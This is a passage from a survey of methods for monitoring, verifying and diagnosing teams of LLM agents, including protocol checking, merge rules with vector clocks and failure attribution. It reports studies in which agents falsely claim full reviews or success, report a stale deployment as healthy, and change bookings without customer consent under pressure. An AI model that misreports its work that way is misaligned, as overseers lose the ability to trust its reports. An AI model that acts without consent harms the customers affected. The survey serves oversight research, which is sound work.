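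Designing a checked protocol cost $4.33 and took about ten minutes on average. Each monitored team run then cost $0.19 and took 93 seconds, while a single agent doing the whole task cost $0.10 and took 304 seconds. The team saves about three and a half minutes per run, so it makes up the design time after three runs, but it always costs more than the single agent. The cost comparison omits the single agent's completion rate, which a designer would need to choose between them.

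### Why strict enforcement lowered completion

The fully enforced runtime had the fewest deadlocks but met all objectives in fewer than half its runs. Xia and colleagues explain that its mediator had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Agents in the monitored runtime could still try another tool call or change their approach, as long as they used permitted channels and locks. Teams in the fully enforced runtime met 78.4% of objectives on average, so many runs completed most of the work and then got stuck near the end.

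Two-thirds of the runs included at least one added fault, which puts an inflexible system at a disadvantage. But the ranking of the runtimes was stable across fault levels, so the added faults don't fully explain the result.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) provides evidence that strictness itself need not have such large drawbacks. Concordat controls the order of steps for a single agent by offering it only the tools allowed at that point. In the experiment, an airline's customer-service agent needed an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers resisted, for example by telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The Concordat agent never did, but this was guaranteed because the same test for "yes" controlled its tools and scored the results.

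With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 runs and the standard agent 112, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 13 runs, only the standard agent succeeded. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 of 50 tasks and the standard agent 20. Because the model also changed, it is hard to attribute this result to the instructions alone, but the Concordat agent's lower completion count with Haiku seems to have come mainly from what it did when blocked.

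The same may be true of TraceFix's mediator. Agents might complete many more tasks under a strict protocol with a route for every likely tool failure, though each extra route would give TLC more states to search.

### Checked and unchecked protocols

In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues tested the value of the search itself by comparing, for each of 15 tasks, a protocol that had failed TLC's check with its repaired version. Both versions used the monitored runtime. Deadlocks or livelocks occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the original protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the repaired ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without added faults, as one would expect if many flaws appear only after a retry.

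This is good evidence that the search finds flaws that matter during real runs, because only the protocol differed while the tools, monitor and tasks stayed the same. But the experiment could only use tasks with a failed protocol, and 30 of the 48 tasks had none. If the 17-point reduction applied to all 18 tasks that needed repairs, and the search made no difference to the rest, the average reduction across the benchmark would be about six points.

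The flaws that TLC finds do not necessarily cause deadlocks in practice. The task with the developer, test agent and reviewer had a circular wait and a reviewer that stopped too early, but none of the nine runs with the flawed protocol ended in deadlock or livelock. In those runs, the agents met every objective with no added faults, 79.2% with one fault and 70.8% with two. With the repaired protocol, they met every objective. TLC shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen or what effect it will have.

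With repaired protocols, 14.1% of runs still deadlocked or livelocked. Agents can depart from the order of steps in their prompts, and the monitor does not stop them. Repairs that simplified a protocol to save search time helped less consistently than repairs that removed a deadlock.

### How much of the gain comes from the monitor

The comparison between the monitored and prompts-only runtimes comes closest to isolating the monitor's effect, because agents in both had the same tools and protocol-based prompts. The monitor raised full completion by 12 percentage points and reduced deadlocks and livelocks by the same amount. With 432 runs in each group, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although nine runs of the same task are not fully independent.

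The monitor both detects a bad operation and prevents it, so the comparison does not show how much detection alone contributes. A version that let the operation through and then warned the agent would help separate the two effects. If the warning worked almost as well as blocking the operation, detection would account for most of the gain.

The comparison also doesn't show that relationship checks work better than per-agent checks, because none of the four runtimes used strong per-agent checks, such as time limits on waiting or tests of each agent's work. The monitor's list of permitted channels and labels is itself largely a per-agent check, so much of the 12-point gain may come from catching individual mistakes. The paired experiment is stronger evidence for checking relationships, because deadlocks and unread messages depend on the combined steps of several agents.

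Xia and colleagues also built the tasks themselves and chose ones that require agents to share resources. Teams whose members work separately would gain less. The later systems described here used other tasks, so their results do not show whether the TraceFix figures hold elsewhere.

Finally, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are small models, and stronger ones might follow a protocol well enough to need less monitoring. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested larger models on the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When all the agents acted at once without a coordination rule, the deadlock rate was 25% for GPT-5.2, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random had a rate of 13%. These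 figures include cases where a philosopher could still have put a fork down, so they overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck.

Gemini avoided deadlock in all 20 runs when one paragraph in the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first. Three rounds of discussion before each action worked equally well, but one round made little difference. A more capable model may therefore still need a protocol, but in a simple task it may follow one without a monitor. Prompts were not enough for the prompts-only teams in TraceFix or the agents at Cursor, perhaps because the TraceFix protocols were longer and included retries, and the Cursor agents had to handle a lock correctly over long runs.

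### Warning agents instead of blocking them

Agents can also produce a wrong result without breaking any of TraceFix's four rules. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a cluster of servers where several services were running a faulty software version. Agent A listed the affected services and began to repair them. Before A finished, agent B read the version of one service and set up a trial copy with the same version. A then repaired the services on its list, which did not include the new copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy was still running the faulty version.

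Locks could prevent this if each agent kept a lock on everything it had read or changed until it finished. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an LLM agent may reason for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, while a tool call often takes milliseconds. Its teammates would spend most of that time waiting. Agents could instead work without locks and check for conflicts at the end, but then a conflict can waste all the reasoning based on outdated information.

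Khan (2026) measured some of these costs in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Locking made a run cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one workload, a check before writing used about 8% more tokens (pieces of text). Khan also gave a computer-checked proof that detectors for four errors of this kind are sound and complete. The proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is usually not true of LLM agents.

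Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that warns agents about conflicts. It fixes an order for the agents at the start but lets them work at the same time. If one agent changes something that another has already read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. CoAgent can also undo changes made in the wrong order.

Lyu and colleagues tested it on ten tasks with many conflicts. Its results were correct almost as often (within 5%) as when the agents worked one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast. Conventional locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as working one at a time. Without coordination, the agents passed 13% of trials.

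This approach depends on agents judging correctly whether a warning is relevant. Even with a low-cost model, an agent misjudged this in only 5% of trials, but a lock does not depend on that judgement. Warnings suit changes that an agent can undo, such as an edit to a file. They come too late if two agents have already used the same instrument at once and ruined a sample.

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines enforcement with more freedom for the agents. An agent can work as it likes, but its output remains a proposal until it passes the required checks, after which it can become part of the team's shared state.

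Cursor eventually avoided most of these conflicts by having its agents share less. In the final design that Lin describes, each worker edits its own copy of the code, does not communicate with other workers, and reports back only when finished. Xia and colleagues note that separate copies work well for files but not for a laboratory instrument, which nobody can duplicate for each agent.

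## A code merge that depends on other agents' results

Coding agents that work on separate copies of a program eventually have to combine their changes. Before they do, other agents usually test each change, or patch, and search it for security holes. These test and security results go out of date as soon as somebody revises the patch.

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) uses a team of four agents as an example. An Orchestrator sends each patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which review it at the same time. The Orchestrator also sends a merge proposal to a Committer, which decides whether to merge. Either reviewer can correct its first report, for example when a later test fails.

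Suppose version 1 of a patch passes its tests, but the Security agent finds a vulnerability in it. A coder fixes the vulnerability in version 2, and the Security agent clears that version. The Orchestrator then proposes merging version 2 before the TestRunner has started testing it. The Committer has a report of "passed" from the TestRunner and one of "cleared" from the Security agent. Both are true, but the first is about version 1. Checking each agent separately finds nothing wrong, even though nobody has tested version 2 and the security fix may have broken something.

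The team may merge when both results and the proposal concern version 1, or when all three concern version 2. Combining parts of these two allowed states can give a version 1 test result with a version 2 proposal, which the rule forbids. The allowed states therefore don't form a product set, so checking each agent separately is not enough to find the failure.

Stale results also cause trouble in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims that coding agents made about their work, then withdrew or corrected when users challenged them. Twelve credited a real result to the wrong version. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*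 (2026) counted 36 cases of inconsistent state among problems that users of open-source agent teams had reported. This category includes agents reading different versions of the same data.

A version check is simple if all the agents edit files in one shared workspace. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that records the version of every file an agent reads and treats an edit as invalid if any of those files has changed since. Agents without a shared workspace can only use the information that has reached them.

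### What an agent can know when it decides

A message sequence chart shows what information has reached each agent. It has a vertical line for each agent, with the agent's events (sending, receiving, acting and deciding) in order from top to bottom. An arrow connects the sending of each message to its receipt. An earlier event is visible from a later one if a path leads from the first to the second, down the lines and along the arrows. Without such a path, the agent at the later event can't know about the earlier one, even if it happened an hour before.

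Bollig's Causal Past Logic, which adapts a logic that Sen and co-workers published in 2004, states rules about this visible past. It has two main operators:

- **Latest visible event.** @A picks out the last event on agent A's line that is visible from the current one. @A.x is the value of variable x at that event, and @A(φ) means that condition φ held there.
- **Since.** "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some event on an agent's line and that φ has held at every later event on that line up to the present one.

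The merge rule has four parts, all of which must hold when the Committer decides:

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| @TestRunner.candidate = candidate | The latest visible test status concerns the proposed version |
| @Security.candidate = candidate | The latest visible security status concerns the proposed version |
| @TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed) | The tests have passed, with no later visible failure or restart |
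| @Security((status ≠ critical and status ≠ pending) since status = cleared) | The scan has cleared the patch, with no later visible critical problem or restart |

When the TestRunner starts on a new version, it sets its candidate to that version and its status to "pending" in a single step. After the required tests have passed, it may run additional ones, which changes its status to "checking" without cancelling the pass. The third condition uses "since" because a rule that required the latest status to be "passed" would block the merge during every additional test.

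Without the condition "status ≠ pending", the rule could let the Committer merge an untested version. Suppose version 1 has passed and the TestRunner has just started on version 2. The TestRunner's candidate now matches the proposal, and no failure has followed version 1's pass, so the rule's other conditions are met.

The logic also has to handle the case where the Committer can see no event from the Security agent. Both conditions about Security are then false, so the merge has to wait. A misplaced "not" in the rule can remove this protection. "Not (@Security.status = critical)" is true when no Security event is visible, because the part in brackets is false. "@Security(status ≠ critical)" is safer because it is false in that case.

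### A run in which the merge goes ahead

To work out which events are visible, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events of each agent lie in its visible past. The order here is Orchestrator, TestRunner, Security, Committer. Suppose the team reviews a single patch. In its first two events, the Orchestrator sends the patch to the TestRunner and the Security agent, and in its third it sends the merge proposal. The TestRunner goes through six events:

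| Event | What happens | Status | Third condition | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Receives the patch | pending | False | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| T2 | Required tests pass | passed | True | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| T3 | Starts additional tests | checking | True | (1, 3, 0, 0) |
| T4 | Sends its report to the Committer | checking | True | (1, 4, 0, 0) |
| T5 | An additional test fails | failed | False | (1, 5, 0, 0) |
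| T6 | Sends a correction to the Committer | failed | False | (1, 6, 0, 0) |

The TestRunner can evaluate "since" without searching its history. "φ since ψ" is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous event. At T3, for example, the status is neither "failed" nor "pending" and the condition was true at T2, so it stays true.

Every message carries its sender's clock, along with the sender's latest known values for all agents. The recipient compares the two clocks and copies the values for each agent on which the sender's clock is ahead. It then keeps the larger number in each position and adds one for its own event. The Committer's clock develops as follows:

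1. The Security agent's report arrives with the clock (2, 0, 3, 0). The Committer's clock becomes (2, 0, 3, 1).
2. The TestRunner's report from T4 arrives with the clock (1, 4, 0, 0). The Committer copies the TestRunner's values, and its clock becomes (2, 4, 3, 2).
3. The merge proposal arrives with the clock (3, 0, 0, 0). The Committer's clock becomes (3, 4, 3, 3).
4. The Committer evaluates the rule, and its clock becomes (3, 4, 3, 4).

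The latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer is T4, where the candidate matches and the third condition is true. The Security agent's conditions also hold, so the Committer merges the patch. By then the TestRunner has reached T6, but its correction is still in transit. When the correction arrives, its clock shows six TestRunner events, while the Committer's shows four. The rule becomes false, but the Committer has already merged the patch.

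Under Bollig's definition, the Committer applied the rule correctly, because no failure was visible when it decided. A monitor that read a central log ordered by sending time would have blocked the merge, but only if every agent's events reached the log before the decision.

The clocks do help when news reaches the Committer through another agent. If the TestRunner had told the Orchestrator about the failure before the Orchestrator sent the proposal, the proposal would have carried the TestRunner's "failed" values, and the Committer would have blocked the merge. The clocks also prevent errors when messages arrive out of order. If the correction arrives before the original report, the Committer already has a clock value of six for the TestRunner when the report arrives with a four, so it doesn't copy the outdated pass.

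### What the proof covers

Bollig proves that after every event, the local monitor's result for a rule matches the rule's definition applied to the full chart. The main step is showing that the clocks count correctly. The TestRunner events visible to the Committer are always the first k on the TestRunner's line, for some number k. When the Committer receives a message from an agent that can see the first m, it can then see the first k or the first m, whichever is more, so keeping the larger number gives the correct count. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed the argument for the algorithm, but not for the Python code that implements it.

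The monitor is therefore sound and complete for violations of the rule as written, which concerns visible events. It is neither sound nor complete for determining whether the patch currently has an unresolved failure, which a project manager might want to know, because it misses failures whose reports are still in transit and blocks good patches whose test results have not yet arrived.

The Committer could reduce the first problem by asking the TestRunner for its current status just before merging. The reply would include every failure found before it was sent, but another test could still fail while the reply was on its way. To rule this out, the TestRunner would have to stop testing until the merge was over, for example by giving up a lock like the ones TraceFix uses.

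The monitor takes little computing time. For the merge rule, Bollig measured 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and 1.2 KB of extra data on each message. The extra data grows with the size of the team, and for a rule with 16 conditions it rose from 1.1 KB with monitor data for two agents to 17 KB with data for 32. The largest rule tested, with 128 conditions on 128 variables, took up to 3 milliseconds and added 58 KB. These times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but the delay would hardly matter because LLM agents often take seconds to reply.

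### When "passed" is not true

The proof also takes every status as given. If the Security agent sets its status to "cleared" without having read the patch, the rule still holds and the Committer merges it.

This is a realistic risk. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on file-review tasks such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file it was supposed to review. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, its final report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

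Using a fixed status field instead of prose doesn't solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in which older models had recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database. They had recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, agents falsely claimed success in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The three types of task also differ in other ways, so the customer's check may not explain the whole difference.

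False reports are also common in everyday programming. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Their detector, which compares a report with the agent's own log, found 87% of these claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. This per-agent check can catch false reports that the merge rule can't detect, while the merge rule catches true reports about the wrong version, which can look correct in the reporting agent's log.

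A safer design takes the status from a source other than the model's own report. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The program that runs the tests could set the status to "passed" itself, so that the TestRunner's model could not change it. This works less well for a security review, where the result often depends on the model's judgement, because a program can record which files the agent opened but not whether it understood them.

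### Two related designs: ZipperGen and Concordat

Causal Past Logic extends ZipperGen, the framework introduced in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. In ZipperGen, a programmer writes one global workflow for the whole team, and the framework derives each agent's program by keeping only the steps that involve that agent. Every message appears once in the global workflow, so each send in one agent's program has a matching receive in another's.

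Decisions complicate this when they affect which messages another agent should expect. In one example, a Planner decides whether a plan needs review. If it does, a Reviewer sends comments to an Orchestrator while an Executor carries out the plan and sends the Orchestrator its result. If the Orchestrator doesn't know what the Planner decided, it can't tell whether to wait for comments. ZipperGen therefore adds a control message from the Planner to every other agent whose steps depend on the decision.

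With these messages in place, any partial run can continue to a proper end, so the agents can't deadlock and there is no need for a search like TraceFix's. This guarantee assumes that loops end and every language model call returns, and it doesn't cover what the messages contain. A deadlock-free team can still merge version 2 based on version 1's test results, so the merge needs its own rule.

Sikaroudi's Concordat is based on session types, which describe the order of messages in a conversation, such as "send a number, receive yes or no, end". A compiler can check in advance that an ordinary program follows a session type, but it can't check this for a language model, so Concordat withholds tools during the run.

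Concordat does run some checks in advance. It rejects a protocol if some state is unreachable or has no route to an end. It also rejects a modified agent that takes a forbidden shortcut. For example, if the original refund agent has to verify the customer's identity and get human approval, Concordat rejects a faster version that skips these steps.

In the airline experiment, the standard agent changed bookings without a "yes" only when customers pressured it. With cooperative customers and Claude Haiku 5.5, neither agent broke the rule, and each completed 44 of 50 tasks. Checking the outcome would have missed most of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave eight of them full marks because the final bookings were correct.

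Under Concordat's rule, any message containing "yes" unlocks the tools that change bookings. Sikaroudi notes that this would include "yes, but not that one". The rule also doesn't record which change the customer agreed to, a gap similar to a missing version number on a test result, so the agent could describe one change and make another. Ferrando describes the problem more generally. If a monitor's input doesn't include the task an approval belongs to, approval for one task can look the same as approval for another.

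Sikaroudi leaves a version in which several agents share one protocol for future work, so the experiment says little about relationships within a team.

### Who writes the rules

All three designs need someone to write the rules, and a proof that a monitor applies a rule correctly doesn't help if the rule is wrong. Programmers who know temporal logic are scarce, so several research groups have tested whether language models can write the rules.

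Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows, three times each. In the harder one, a pass had to stay in effect during further checking, a failure had to cancel it, and a later pass had to restore it. All six final workflows were correct, and the harder ones gave the right result for all 27 possible sequences of three updates. In one run, the agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, but caught the mistake with its own tests. Neither task involved different versions of a patch, so it is still unknown whether a model would compare versions and exclude "pending".

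An earlier experiment with ZipperGen shows that a valid workflow can still do the wrong thing. Six older models each had ten attempts at writing a workflow for three calculator agents to do an arithmetic task, with up to eight tries per attempt. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed ZipperGen's checks on the first try, but only six gave the right answer. The other four answered −10 because they replaced only the division by zero with 0, when the instruction was to make the whole expression 0. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four tries on average but got nine right. Three weaker models never produced a workflow that passed the checks.

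Rules drawn from company policies have had more basic defects. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn written policies into rules for an agent's tool calls, then checks the rules. Only 10 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 5 of 53 for a retailer passed. Many of the rejected rules named real tools but could never have worked. A much larger model still made some of the same mistakes, with six of its 91 proposed rules referring to information that their tools don't take.

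Models do better when they can start from a correct specification. In *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026) had models rewrite existing protocols, and between 95.6% and 99.5% of the results were valid replacements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 plain-language requirements into logic and judged the results good enough to be useful. But the formulas used only operators about the future, such as "always" and "until", so the study doesn't test rules with "since".

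Most of these systems keep a person in the process. In *Soteria* (2026), the developers inspect every generated rule by hand. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates each formula back into plain language so that a reviewer can compare it with the original policy. In its tests on customer-service procedures, enforcing the rules raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. These procedures were already written as explicit lists of conditions, which makes them easier to translate than ordinary policy documents.

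Developers can also test a rule on records of past runs, as *NOMOS* does to find rules that are well formed but block the wrong actions. A team could replay its old merges and see which ones the new rule would have stopped. The records need to include merges that the Orchestrator proposed before the TestRunner had finished. Otherwise, the faulty rule without "status ≠ pending" would give the same results as the correct one.

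## Finding which agent broke the relationship

In the merge example, the Committer merged version 2 of a patch based on version 1's test result. A monitor can detect the mismatch, but the alarm doesn't show which agent to correct. The Orchestrator may have proposed the merge too early, or the Committer may have failed to compare version numbers. The helicopter pilots looked for contradictory beliefs in such cases. Another approach starts from the stated relationships.

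### Which agents would have to change

Model-based diagnosis compares a system's behaviour with a model of how it should behave, then looks for the faulty parts that would explain the difference. *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2005) applied it to teams. The paper's model contains two kinds of constraint. Concurrence requires two agents to take particular actions at the same time, and mutual exclusion forbids them from doing so. A diagnosis is a set of agents whose actions would have to change for every constraint to hold. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough.

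Suppose three robots share a doorway that only one may enter at a time. A and B both enter while C waits. The rule allows four combinations:

| No. | Allowed combination | Robots that would have to change | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All wait | A and B | No |
| 2 | Only A enters | B | Yes |
| 3 | Only B enters | A | Yes |
| 4 | Only C enters | A, B and C | No |

The minimal diagnoses are {A} and {B}, so C is no longer suspected. The two diagnoses are the same size and the rule doesn't favour either, but another stated relationship could distinguish between them. For example, if a scheduler has given the turn to A, and robots may enter only on their turn, the minimal diagnoses become {B} and {A, scheduler}.

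The diagnosis with the fewest agents can be wrong even when it is the most likely. If each agent independently fails 1% of the time, a single fault is about 100 times as likely as a particular pair of faults. But when both attack helicopters missed the way-point, the minimal diagnoses were {scout} and {both attackers}, and choosing the smaller one would have meant blaming the scout, the only pilot with the right plan.

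Kalech and Kaminka also proved that the diagnosis problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently as teams grow.

### Tests on robot dogs

In *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms*, Kalech, Kaminka and colleagues tested four ways for a team to diagnose itself. Their Sony Aibo robot dogs crept up on a mock alien. A mission commander told the team leaders when to go and stop, and two followers watched each leader through their cameras.

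In one failure, a follower wrongly thinks that its leader has stopped, so it stops while the other three robots go. If all four must act alike, the minimal diagnoses are {follower} and {commander, leader, other follower}. But the listed constraints forbid only a leader that goes when the commander says stop. They allow a leader and its followers to stop when the commander says go. Kalech and colleagues work through that possibility in a workshop version of the paper, and the second diagnosis shrinks to {leader, other follower}, which shows that one missing rule can change which agents are suspected.

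The algorithms differ in how they search for allowed combinations of actions:

- **Complete search in advance.** The robots list and number every allowed combination before the mission. After a failure, each robot sends its teammates the numbers of the combinations that don't match its own action. In the doorway example, A would send 1, 3 and 4, B would send 1, 2 and 4, and C would send only 4. The robots that sent the same number form a candidate diagnosis, and the team drops any that are not minimal.
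- **Complete search after the failure.** The robots do the same, but compile the list only when they need it. This suits teams whose constraints change during the mission.
- **Asynchronous backtracking.** Robots have a fixed order of priority, and lower-ranked ones give way until the team finds one allowed combination. The diagnosis consists of the robots whose actions differ from it.
- **Stochastic search.** In each round, a robot that could reduce the number of violations changes its action with a set probability. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds.

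Kalech and colleagues tested 13 failures, from single faults to a combination of four faults. They ran teams of four both on physical robots and in simulation, with identical results, and simulated teams of seven and ten. The time and message columns below are averages for teams of ten, while the error rates cover all team sizes.

| Algorithm | Time in cycles | Messages | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
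| Complete search in advance | 71 | 90 | Finds every minimal diagnosis |
| Complete search after the failure | 2,620 | 723 | Finds every minimal diagnosis |
| Asynchronous backtracking | 30 | 20 | Wrong diagnosis in 28% of experiments |
| Stochastic search | 216 | 190 | No diagnosis in 33%, wrong diagnosis in 46% |

The researchers were surprised that stochastic search did poorly, because it usually beats backtracking on other constraint problems. They explain that most robots' actions still fit together after a failure, so backtracking starts close to an allowed combination, while a random search may move away from it. However, because lower-ranked robots give way to higher-ranked ones, backtracking can misidentify healthy followers as faulty when their commander has failed.

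The complete searches avoid wrong answers partly by leaving the choice between candidates to someone else. For the doorway, they return both {A} and {B}.

Two of the 13 failures broke no constraint. In both, a robot stopped because of a technical fault, but its selected action was still "go". The constraints apply to selected actions, so the team finds them all satisfied and has to look for the fault inside the robot. All four algorithms also need working communication, so a permanent radio failure would stop them from working.

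### Choosing who diagnoses and whom to question

A team that diagnoses itself jointly doesn't depend on one robot, but its robots must send more messages. A later study, Kalech and Kaminka's *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, separated the choice of the diagnosing robot from the calculation it performs. Khalastchi and Kalech report that the study covered thousands of cases and found that centralising the calculation was critical for reducing communication. For example, in a team of ten, nine robots can report to the tenth in nine messages, whereas a full exchange takes 90. Methods also ran faster if the robots did not reason about one another's beliefs.

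In *Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, Kalech and Kaminka (2008) have the agents in large teams communicate early, before they generate many hypotheses that a message could rule out. The diagnosing agent also questions only a few representative agents. If 100 robots have split into two groups, for example, it might question one from each. According to the 2011 version, combining these techniques made diagnosis highly scalable in both communication and computation. However, a representative's answers may not apply to its whole group, since two robots can take the same wrong action for different reasons.

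*Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) distinguishes diagnosis based on a single observation from diagnosis of behaviour over time. Diagnosing the Aibo robots required only their current actions. A team of LLM agents may fail dozens of steps after the original mistake, so a developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and at which step.

### How accurately models locate failures

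Most benchmarks for LLM teams test whether a method can find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure. For example, if a coder made the decisive error in step 4 and a method picks the coder's message in step 9, it gets the agent right but the step wrong.

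The first benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 runs that failed naturally. Its successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the builders of Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew in advance which error caused each failure.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 runs from the two benchmarks, using the same model as the judge each time. Its own method, also called BLADE, first estimates which earlier messages each step depends on, then examines selected hand-offs and classifies how the receiving agent used the information. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE is designed to separate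 the agent that introduced such an error from those that only passed it on.

| Runs | Failures | Agent accuracy, BLADE | Step accuracy, BLADE | Step accuracy, same judge with the log alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
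| Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

BLADE had the best or joint best step accuracy on all five sets. But in runs from Magentic-One, a team led by an orchestrator, it found the right step in four fifths of injected failures and fewer than a third of the natural failures in the hand-crafted set. These runs also differ in other ways, such as length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of injection alone. Still, a developer debugging a real team will probably get results closer to the lower figure.

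### What the shape of the team adds

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, asked whether knowing which agents communicate with each other helps a judge. They distinguished four patterns of communication, or topologies. In a layered team, each agent passes work to the next. In a centralised team, a hub directs the other agents. In a decentralised team, the agents are peers. In a shared message pool, every agent can read every message.

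In one example, a team was writing a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. That last exchange looks reasonable on its own. But if a judge is told that the team shares a message pool, it has a reason to check whether the tester acted on the earlier request, because the tester could read it.

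Their system, MAScope, works in two stages. In the first, it replaces the agents' names with placeholders and extracts up to 24 relations from the log, such as "controls" or "gives feedback to". Each relation needs a cited message as evidence. A model then uses these relations to assign one of the four topologies. In the second stage, a judge receives the log, the topology, a short description of typical failures and how often each of the 14 MAST failure modes occurred in teams of that kind. Liu and colleagues took these rates from 400 earlier runs.

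The judge then decides which of the 14 modes occurred. Its macro-F1 score is the average of its F1 scores on the individual modes. Missed failures and false alarms both lower an F1 score, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data and judge | Log only | With true topology information |
|---|---|---|
| 851 MAST runs, gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 MAST runs, gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 runs with injected faults, gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
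| 961 runs with injected faults, gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On the MAST runs, the information doubled the score of gpt-mini, the cheaper model, but raised gpt-5.4's score by only 7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already infer much of the structure from the log. MAScope identified the right topology in 93.8% of the MAST runs, and using its labels instead of the true ones lowered gpt-mini's score only to 0.346. For 1,000 runs of a team whose structure stays fixed, Liu and colleagues project a cost about 6% as high as using gpt-5.4 each time.

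The large gain may have little to do with which agents talk to each other. Each of the three software frameworks in the MAST data has only one topology: ChatDev is layered, Magentic-One is centralised and MetaGPT uses a shared pool. So giving the judge the topology and its failure rates also shows it which failures are common in that framework. The published scores don't separate the effect of the rates from the effect of the topology label. Giving the judge failure rates averaged across all teams would be a useful control.

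The runs with injected faults cover more systems, and the gains there were 0.017 and 0.036. Liu and colleagues also built 408 runs in which all four topologies used the same framework, but on these they tested only whether MAScope could recognise the topology (it did in 76.5%), not whether this improved the diagnosis. MAScope identifies only the type of failure, such as an agent ignoring a teammate's input. This narrows the search, but a developer still has to find out which agent did it and when.

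### Replaying a run or auditing it under way

One way to test a suspected step is to change it, let the agents continue from there and see whether they now succeed. AgenTracer uses this method, called counterfactual replay, and Guo and colleagues describe it as a source of training examples for a model that locates failures. In principle, replay most closely matches the definition of a decisive error. But Xia, Gao and colleagues point out in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so repeated tests can identify different steps as the cause.

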